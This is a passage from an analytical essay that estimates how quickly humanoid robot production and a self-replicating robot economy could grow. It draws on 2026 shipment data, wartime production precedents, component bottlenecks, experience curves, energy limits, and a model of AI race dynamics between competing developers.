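If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity rather than work. They still count the trend as some evidence of fast growth, since manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines for humanoids.

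Four-legged robots are a better guide, because customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers sell them for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest cost about $1,600.

Robotic arms do most of the robot work in today's factories, and their numbers grow slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counts more than 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At the rate it forecasts after 2026, yearly installations would take ten years to double. The slow growth is probably due more to demand than to any limit on production. Growth in robotic arms had levelled off before, then picked up again in the 2010s when China expanded its manufacturing.

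### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted just over 22,000 worldwide. The head of a Chinese industry group put shipments at more than 40,000 for China alone, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a count by the research firm IDC, and Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports one by Smart Analytics Global.

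| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 worldwide | over 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide | at least 86% |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide | 95% |
| Chinese industry group | over 40,000 from China | 97% |

Part of the difference comes from what each organisation counts. A company may build a robot, ship it and record the sale at different times. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree, for example, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. These figures differ by less than 10%, so timing alone can't explain a twofold gap. Some analysts also leave out prototypes and robots that a company keeps for its own use.

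The definition of a humanoid could matter more. Unitree excludes wheeled robots from its total, but other counts may include them. The industry group has not disclosed its method, and its figure is hard to reconcile with those of the largest companies. Counterpoint estimates that the two biggest manufacturers, Agibot and Unitree, shipped about 16,700 humanoids in the half-year. If China shipped more than 40,000, other Chinese companies must have shipped over 23,000, but Counterpoint found only about 5,500 from all other manufacturers worldwide.

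The larger figure may also cover more than six months. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026) quotes a Chinese official who said that production had passed 40,000 "by the end of June", which could mean all the humanoids China had ever made. Adding Counterpoint's count of 22,000 for the first half of 2026 to the roughly 16,000 made in 2025 gives about 38,000. However, the same official expected production to exceed 100,000 in 2026, which would be a big jump from 22,000 in the first half. Counterpoint's figure is safer to use because the firm gives separate totals for the main manufacturers.

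China's dominance is much less in doubt. It has 95% or more of the market in three of the four counts, and the 86% in the table covers only the top five companies, all Chinese. China's lead in other robots is smaller. It accounted for nearly 70% of quadruped sales in the first half of 2026, and its factories installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025.

Humanoid robot shipments rose again in the third quarter of 2026, to more than 16,000 by Counterpoint's count, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese news report. That brought the nine-month total to over 38,000. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure. Shipments would then be doubling about every seven months, close to the trend that Denain and Rivière considered unreliable. But their doubts about demand still apply, since only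 18% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to manufacturing and warehouses.

Individual companies can increase production even faster. Zhang Weilan (2026), in *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in two weeks, a pace of about 130,000 a year. These are consumer robots that start at about $3,000, a tenth of the average price of a humanoid, so their production rate is weak evidence of how quickly a company could make robots strong enough for factory work.

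### What happened in past emergencies

To estimate how much faster production could grow, Denain and Rivière looked at wars, when demand for complicated goods rose suddenly. They compared yearly output multipliers before and after demand rose. A multiplier of 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column divides the later multiplier by the earlier one.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
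|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases and apply it to robots. Quadruped output doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or 2.3, each year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2 to 5.1, at which output would double every five to seven months. The study gives five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots, whose output now grows more slowly.

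The chosen range leaves out the highest and lowest ratios in the table. Including them would make the result for quadrupeds three and a half to eight months, so the choice matters mainly at the fast end. Rubber might be a fair comparison for humanoids, because that industry also started from almost nothing, but even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States needed four years to build it.

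The drone case has a low ratio, but it shows that some products hardly need factories. Production of these drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, began in small workshops and rose to more than two million a year.

None of these cases closely matches robots that could replace manual workers. Such robots would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so companies would have stronger reasons to clear every bottleneck. But a company with a good robot could not order whole industries to change what they made, as wartime governments could.

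### Building the factories

Robot output can't rise well above its present trend until new factories are running. Builders have to construct each factory, install and test precise equipment, and get the production line working reliably. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Binder gives 168 days for the same plant, but that figure presumably leaves out some of this work.

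| Project | Time before production can start |
|---|---|
| New factory in China, with unlimited money | 6–9 months |
| New factory in China, usual time | 10–12 months |
| Converted car plant in the United States | 6–10 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |

Converting existing factories saves the most time in the West, because in China a new plant can be ready about as quickly as a converted one. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

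Denain and Rivière's fastest times assume an emergency. Even in China, Unitree plans to take two years to build a production base that would make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year. This shows how unusual it would be to finish in six to nine months, but not that it is impossible, because an ordinary company has less reason to rush and less money to spend than builders would have in an emergency.

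The number of factories needed to make ten million humanoids a year looks manageable. Denain and Rivière base their estimate on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, ten million would take about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 of Tesla's largest plants. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

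RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year, so this estimate assumes at least a twelvefold improvement. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, which suggests this is possible once there is enough demand. A line in Guangdong province is already closer to that scale. *上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超过4万台，广东贡献量如何？* (杭, 2026) reports that the company Leju has opened an automated line there with a capacity of roughly 10,000 robots a year, which finishes a humanoid every 30 minutes. If it ran without a break, it would make about 17,500 a year.

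### Reducers and other parts

The precision reducer, a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint, is the part most likely to run short. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. A reducer trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, but with nearly 100 times the torque. That lets a small motor lift a heavy arm. The gears must also fit together very closely, because slight looseness at the shoulder becomes a large error at the hand.

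A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. In the fairly basic design that Denain and Rivière use, six are planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips. Another four are cycloidal reducers, common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either kind would limit output to

3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

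This is the limit if robot makers buy every one of these reducers. Other industries also need them, so the real limit is lower. The table gives the same calculation for other parts and shows how much their supply would have to grow to make a million humanoids a month.

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's world supply | Increase needed for a million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
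| Strain wave gears (small reducers for wrists and fingers) | 1 million | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million | 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million | 5-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 3-fold |

Denain and Rivière think they probably underestimated the supply of the parts below the reducers, because manufacturers publish little data. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that robots could use far more of them without causing a shortage.

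More dexterous hands would make the reducer problem worse. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and a design like that could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. However, robots with simple grippers can do many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing.

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Their tolerances are in micrometres, thousands of times coarser than the nanometres of chipmaking, and they can be made without clean rooms. Chinese companies are taking business from the established Japanese ones by accepting lower profits and investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on present plans, and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold after a jump in demand. A 30-fold rise over three years would mean multiplying output by 3.1 each year, and American tank production grew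 faster than that in the Second World War.

### Production by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027, when humanoid output is about 200,000 a year. The 2026 figures fit this starting point fairly well. Third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 64,000 a year, and if that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

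Companies then spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid growth. The table gives the yearly production rates the world might reach by the end of 2030. The top figure for quadrupeds is close to the most that reducer supply could support.

| Type of robot | Clearly or easily achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
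| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | – |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Applying the wartime growth rates directly to humanoids would give 10 to 30 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière prefer the lower range because manufacturers would have to expand reducer supply and build factories at the same time, and both are slow to start.

Market analysts expect much less. In April 2026, IDC (2026) forecast just over 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, and by September it had raised this to more than 750,000. Smart Analytics Global put the market at 500,000, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). These forecasts don't contradict the Epoch study, because they are for a market in which robots improve gradually, while the study is about what would happen after a sudden leap. They do show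 that even the study's lowest range depends on that leap.

### The gap between the study and *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That is 12 million a year, slightly above the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids, and it comes two years earlier than their estimate. Starting the scenario later would not remove the difference, because Denain and Rivière allow three years from the jump in demand, while the zones reach a million a month in less than a year, and in one ending within about five months of the first factory conversions.

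Manufacturers shipped about 5,300 humanoids a month in the third quarter of 2026. Output would have to rise nearly 190-fold to reach a million a month. To get there in the two years to the end of 2028, it would have to multiply by almost 14 each year. The fastest wartime multiplier in the study is 4.65.

The gap is smaller if "robot" is defined as broadly as in *AI 2027*. The world already installs about 55,000 industrial robots a month, and the scenario also counts self-driving vehicles. Car companies could make hundreds of thousands of those a month by adding sensors and computers to existing models. A million robots of all kinds a month is therefore much easier to believe than a million humanoids, but self-driving cars can't do the assembly, repair and construction that a robot economy needs.

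To reach a million humanoids a month on the *AI 2027* schedule, superintelligence would have to shorten plant conversion times. Even six to ten months is too long for the faster of the scenario's two endings. AI could save time by finishing the designs, choosing suppliers and ordering equipment before a crew enters the building. It could also find faults in the new line faster than human engineers. Floor space would be a smaller problem, because American car plants already make about a million cars a month and a humanoid takes up roughly as much factory space as a car.

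Reducer production would be harder to increase, because the companies that make reducers would need new machine tools from other factories. A 24-fold rise within a year would be much faster than the 10- to 30-fold rise that Denain and Rivière think possible in three years. Superintelligence might avoid the shortage by designing robots that need fewer reducers. It could replace legs with wheels, leave out joints that a job doesn't require, or use larger, slower motors that need less gearing. If it cut the number of scarce reducers per robot from ten to two, with the same mix of types, supply would have to rise only about fivefold. But it would also have to avoid creating a new shortage, such as of motors or the magnets inside them.

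A fivefold rise in a year is close to what American rubber makers managed, so a design that needs few reducers makes the schedule much more plausible. Production of the other parts would still have to rise at the same time. Robots could eventually help make them, but only after the first large batches had left the factories. Most humanoid makers are in China, often close to their suppliers, so an American company would have to import many of its parts or develop its own suppliers.

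The Epoch study therefore doesn't rule out the build-out in *AI 2027*. Even without superintelligence, production could reach a few million humanoids a year within three years of a breakthrough. But to reach the scenario's twelve million a year within one year, superintelligence would have to outpace every wartime precedent in the study by a wide margin.

### Chip plants and power stations

Some parts of the supply chain, such as chip plants, take longer to build than robot factories. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. Its first plant in Japan took a little over two and a half years, from 2022 to late 2024. At those speeds, a chip plant begun at the end of 2027 would open between the second half of 2030 and the middle of 2031, too late to supply chips for the early build-out.

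Existing chip plants might be able to supply the first robots. Making 12 million robots a year would add little demand for the chips in their bodies, because the world makes about 100 times as many smartphones. The AI that controls the robots could need far more chips. Binder assumes that one $425,000 server can replace 130 workers. If each robot replaced one worker, 12 million robots would need about 92,000 servers. These would cost $39 billion, a fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies already spend on data centres each year. But if the AI needed 100 times as much computing power, which Binder's wide range allows, the servers would cost $3.9 trillion, and a shortage of chips would hold back the build-out more than a shortage of reducers.

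Building times for power stations vary widely. A solar farm can take about a year once its owners have land, permits and a grid connection, though in the United States connections often take several years. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took about ten years each. Gas plants are quicker to build than reactors, but by 2025 buyers of large gas turbines were waiting years for delivery. Companies can get power sooner by using smaller generators, as Musk's company xAI did when it ran its Memphis data centre partly on portable gas turbines.

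Robots themselves would use little electricity at first. If each one drew 500 watts on average, 12 million would need six gigawatts, a little over 1% of what the United States uses now. A billion robots would need 500 gigawatts, roughly as much as the whole country uses now, and the mines, steelworks and data centres that supported them would add to that. In Binder's model, electricity supply takes about four years to double. Superintelligence could probably build and power a few million robots without speeding up that growth, but not a billion.

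## Whether growth would keep accelerating, and what would stop it

If technology stopped improving, a robot economy that doubled every year or so would keep doubling at that pace until it ran short of a resource it needed. Forethought expects technology to improve as the robots multiply, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. When a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many in a year, and the growth rate doubles.

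For growth to keep accelerating, nearly everything a factory uses has to become cheaper, not just the robots, because buildings, machinery and metal make up most of the cost of growth in Binder's model.

### Experience curves

The evidence that costs would fall comes from experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to the total number of units ever made. T. P. Wright first described the pattern in 1936, in aircraft production. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) uses the standard form:

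c = c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−α)

Here c is the cost of one unit, z is cumulative production, and c₀ and z₀ are their starting values. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), so halving the cost takes 1/α doublings. For example, the price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time installed capacity doubled, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*. At that rate, the price halves after about three doublings.

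Forethought found no reliable curve for robots, so it collected figures for other sectors. The last column shows them as the fall in cost per doubling.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Farming | 2–10 | 7–29% |
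| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, from the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. This reading is fairly optimistic, since three of the ranges extend to ten doublings and ARK published no raw data. The figures for farming, chips and the whole economy also count cumulative research spending instead of units made. Applying them to robots assumes that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. Forethought thinks this is roughly reasonable, because more robots would provide more data and more chances to experiment.

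### Why the simple model reaches infinity in six years

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the cost halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, and the three after that take 0.75 years.

| Years since the start | Robots, compared with the start | Doubling time from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months |
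| 4.5 | 64 | 3 months |
| 5.25 | 512 | 6.5 weeks |
| 5.63 | 4,096 | 3.3 weeks |

The series 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … adds up to six, so all later growth, however large, fits within six years of the start. If halving the cost took only one doubling, the limit would be two years, and if it took five doublings, the limit would be ten years. These figures assume that costs fall in steps. If costs fell smoothly, the six-year limit would drop to 4.3 years.

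Economists have found the same behaviour in more general models. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines learn from data, and each extra piece of data may help much less than the one before. Output still becomes infinite in a finite time, because the economy keeps reinvesting and productivity rises as a fixed power of output, even if that power is small.

No real economy could follow this path to the end. After 27 doublings, it would be doubling every 17 hours, which is less time than a new concrete floor takes to harden. Growth could also slow well before it reached physical limits, as Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out for AI progress.

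Construction time would slow the acceleration early on. Binder shows in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that once building takes about as long as output takes to double, making capital cheaper adds much less to growth. The table applies the delay formula from his one-industry example, g = g₀ × e^(−gτ), with an average delay τ of three months and a growth rate g₀ that would double output every year if there were no delay.

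| Times the cost of capital has halved | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 6.5 weeks | 3 months |
| 10 | 9 hours | 17 days |

With a fixed delay, growth still accelerates, but output never becomes infinite in a finite time. AI would presumably shorten the delay too, but not to zero.

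### How far the curves can be trusted

Experience curves relate cost to cumulative output, which doubles much faster for a new product than for an old one. Manufacturers shipped more humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper so far and now produce 23 million a year. Even if annual output started doubling every year, that total would take more than four and a half years to double. Robots could therefore become much cheaper long before the materials and older machines that a robot economy also needs do.

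Production may not be the main cause of falling costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that when production grows at a steady exponential rate, forecasts of cost based on cumulative production are similar to forecasts based on time alone. Past data therefore can't easily show whether costs fell because companies made more units or because researchers had more years to work.

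This matters a great deal for a robot economy because it would pack decades of production into a few years. If costs halved every three years regardless of output, an economy that started with a one-year doubling time would double three times in the first three years and six times in the next three. It would be 512 times larger after six years, but it would never reach infinity. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since AI researchers could do more each year but would still have to wait for some experiments.

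Superintelligence might also learn more from each robot it built. Learning ten times as much per robot would be like having made ten times as many, which is a little over three extra doublings. If the cost halves every three doublings, this would roughly halve it once, and each further halving would again take three doublings. A lasting change would require fewer doublings per halving. If superintelligence needed only 1.5, the six years in the example would become three.

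Materials limit how far costs can fall. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts commodities with technologies, whose costs people often model with experience curves. Chemistry sets the minimum energy needed to make a tonne of metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and that this ratio has barely changed in decades. Better designs can use less metal, but more experience won't cut the energy needed to make each tonne a hundredfold.

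Any input that stays expensive would eventually limit growth. Buildings and other structures make up about 49% of the value of the capital in Binder's model, so if everything else became free but construction costs never fell, the growth rate could only about double. This is the weak-link problem that Jones and Tonetti describe. Full automation would remove the human weak links, but not slow construction or scarce materials. Forethought acknowledges that a type of capital with a worse experience curve could hold back growth if nothing could replace it.

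### The Earth's limit and the comparison with animals

Forethought considers whether the Earth would run out of room for robots before growth became very fast. It expects energy to be the limit. The Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and a human body uses about 100 watts. If robots were as efficient as people and ran on 5% of the sunlight, the Earth could support

0.05 × 2 × 10^17 / 100 = 10^14 robots

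or 100 trillion. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Forethought wrote, so their number could grow by nine orders of magnitude, or about 30 doublings. Starting from a one-year doubling time, Forethought calculates that the last doublings would take a few days if halving the cost took five doublings, a few hours if it took three, and less than a second if it took one. That last figure is shorter than the time light takes to travel the width of the Earth, so the steepest curve clearly can't hold for that long.

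Much of this growth would happen before a robot economy could start to reproduce itself. The one-year doubling time is for an economy that makes all its own machines, which would presumably already have many millions of robots. It would also start with existing mines and steelworks, which could not grow by anything close to nine orders of magnitude. The human economy uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. Forethought's 5% of sunlight is 10,000 terawatts, 500 times as much. Without better energy efficiency, an economy the size of today's could double only nine times within that limit. If every three doublings halved costs, its doubling time would fall from a year to about six and a half weeks, not to a few hours.

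Forethought also looks at how fast animals multiply. In warm conditions, a fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. Flies are weak and have very simple brains, so Forethought uses rats as a more cautious example, since their numbers double in about six weeks in good conditions. Forethought concludes that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

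Critics doubt that biology sets the limit. Evolution did not select for the fastest possible factory, and engineers have built aircraft that fly many times faster than any bird. On this view, a superintelligence should be able to build a robot economy that grows faster than a population of fruit flies.

However, the comparison also favors robots, because flies and rats multiply quickly when they have plenty of food, which other organisms have grown for them. A robot economy would have to build its own equivalent, including power stations, mines and smelters. Animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they are poor evidence about how long an entire industrial system would take to do the same.

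### Oil, electricity and the energy cost of growth

Binder expects oil to be the first resource to run short. His essay predicts that cheap reserves will run out once the economy has grown severalfold, while the appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the limit earlier. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. With present methods, doubling the world's physical capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion.

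Natural gas could support a fivefold expansion, perhaps tenfold. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. To avoid this, the economy would need to run on electricity from other sources, which take more capital to build. The table shows Binder's results with factories running day and night and all output reinvested.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
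|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, costs projected for 2030 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with batteries, costs projected for 2030 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

Electrification at today's costs would thus push the doubling time close to two years. The solar figures may be too optimistic because they include only four hours of storage, which a reader commenting on *AI Industrial Takeoff* said is not nearly enough for a reliable supply.

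*Energy and Growth* (Lemoine, 2025) also concludes that only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can support growth in the long run. The panels must either yield enough energy relative to the energy used to make them, or be built by robots that are themselves built using robots and energy.

A power system can't multiply faster than it can collect the energy needed to build another one. The time this takes is called the energy payback time, P, and it limits the growth rate to

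g ≤ 1/P

Binder estimates that present solar power has a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting the whole supply chain. Output would therefore take at least about 1.1 years to double, even if nothing else limited growth.

But today's panels contain a lot of material because they have to last 25 years. In an economy that doubled every few months, panels would need to last only about a year. Binder designed a minimal system for this, with help from the AI model Claude. Its panels are thin plastic films that unroll across the ground like the sheets farmers use to cover soil, and its batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron. With power lines 1,000 km long, the system could generate the energy used to make its materials in about ten days. After including the factories that make the system and transport delays, Binder estimates a doubling time of between ten days and a month.

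These are limits for energy alone, and the design relies on parts that nobody has made at scale. Researchers have tested one battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. Binder also thinks robots and chips could be harder to speed up than energy, because their supply chains are longer. Still, the calculation shows that energy needn't stop the doubling time from falling below a year. It also makes a doubling time of a few hours very implausible for any economy that has to store power overnight and send it over long distances.

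### Minerals, land and heat

Minerals would limit growth less than oil would. Mining is only about 1% of output, so its costs could rise a lot without slowing growth much. In Binder's model, if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

Copper is the bulk metal most likely to limit growth. Typical ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would be using ore with about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are bound in ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, although motors and transformers would be somewhat larger. Building about 100 terawatts of Binder's thin panels would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, so builders would need other sources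 or a different design.

Forethought doubts that raw materials will be a strong limit, because shortages have never capped economic growth. A reader of Forethought's note replied that nothing has ever capped growth, since the economy is still growing. The same argument would therefore rule out every limit. Binder's metal-by-metal estimates are better evidence, but they cover only a tenfold expansion, which is a little over three doublings.

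Land would eventually run out too. Binder calculates that his panels could supply about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. Forethought's figure of 10,000 terawatts would require covering about half of the planet's surface, oceans included. People would presumably want to keep most of the land for farms, forests and homes. Covering a tenth of it would supply 600 terawatts, 30 times what the world uses now. That would allow about five doublings at present efficiency. An economy that halved its costs every three doublings would by then be doubling about every four months.

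Nuclear power and fusion need much less land than solar panels, but they add heat to the planet. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels can absorb more of it than the soil they cover. If reactors released 10,000 terawatts of heat, they would add about 20 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy Central calculates that if energy use keeps growing at the present rate, in 400 years people would use more energy than Earth receives from the sun, and the surface would be hot enough to boil water. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that point in just over 13 years.

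None of these limits would stop the first few doublings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that so much energy and material lies unused that growth could continue to a very high plateau. An economy 30 times the size of today's would be well below most physical limits, but it could still cause severe pollution, and people might choose to stop growth earlier.

### Nanotechnology

The fastest growth that Forethought considers would require nanotechnology, the last of its three stages. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call it atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for weekly doublings.

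Machines could benefit from being smaller without being microscopic. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that an automated machine shop could double in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of the normal size. Many industrial processes speed up in proportion as the equipment shrinks, although ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule. The small machines could then build larger ones when people needed full-size goods. The estimate comes from one engineer's rough analysis, which leaves open how well small machines could make large ones.

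Nanotechnology raises the same problem in a more extreme form. Copying a simple organism quickly is not enough, because the copies must eventually make chips, vehicles and everything else a modern economy uses. Forethought suggests that the machines might have something like instincts that make them stop multiplying and start building, or might take instructions from AI. Fruit flies can't do this, because there is no general way to program a fly's brain.

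Even perfect nanomachines would need energy. Binder argues that nanomachines that stored power overnight and moved it across a country would face almost the same costs as his solar power system and would still take weeks to double. If they did all their work where they collected the sunlight, he can't rule out energy production doubling in several days. Physics might allow such machines, but that isn't evidence that superintelligence could develop them soon.

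## Whether competition would stop builders from holding back

Physical limits would not stop the first few doublings, so an early slowdown would happen only if people chose to build less or to wait. The faster the growth, the further a country falls behind if it waits while others build. If output doubles every year, a country that waits a year ends up with half as much as a rival that doesn't.

### Why builders would press on

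Companies would want to build robots for profit even if they had no rivals. Binder's robot pays for itself in six weeks. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo values automating the whole economy at roughly $40 trillion a year. Governments would want the growth too. Sytsma calculates that by 2045 an economy with AI agents would on average be nearly four times as large as one that used AI only as a tool.

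Fear of a rival is a separate motive for racing. According to *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay critical of the race, American AI companies and the Trump administration argue that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate almost every sector, and that losing would hand control of the world to Beijing. A government that raced only out of fear might stop if it could be sure that China had stopped.

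A government that hoped for lasting dominance would not hold back even if its rival paused, because the pause would make winning easier. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and make it last.

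Amodei's hope also reflects a belief that one's own side would use the power better. A company can believe the same about itself and its rivals. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the critic CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's behaviour as a race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, so that it can then pause and use its lead for safety research. Any company that considers its rivals careless has a moral reason to stay ahead of them, and its rivals may think the same about it.

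### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race could lead careful people to take large risks. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

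A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its choice, all of them choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

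s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

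More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. But more teams can reduce the risk slightly when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

Teams take fewer risks when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, than when they know their own or everyone's. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader therefore cuts its precautions when a rival is close, but can choose complete safety if its lead is large enough.

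This supports using a lead to buy time. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives buying time to manage risks as one reason to extend America's lead over China, and export controls on chips are one way to try to extend it. But a lead helps only if it is long enough and the leader uses it to work on safety, and CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month.

Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. In the model, teams also can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share technology or agree to take more precautions. Real companies do face a trade-off between safety and speed, however. The American think tank IFP (2025) warns that AI companies risk falling behind if they invest enough in security to keep out China's best state-backed hackers.

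### Binder's argument that someone would say yes

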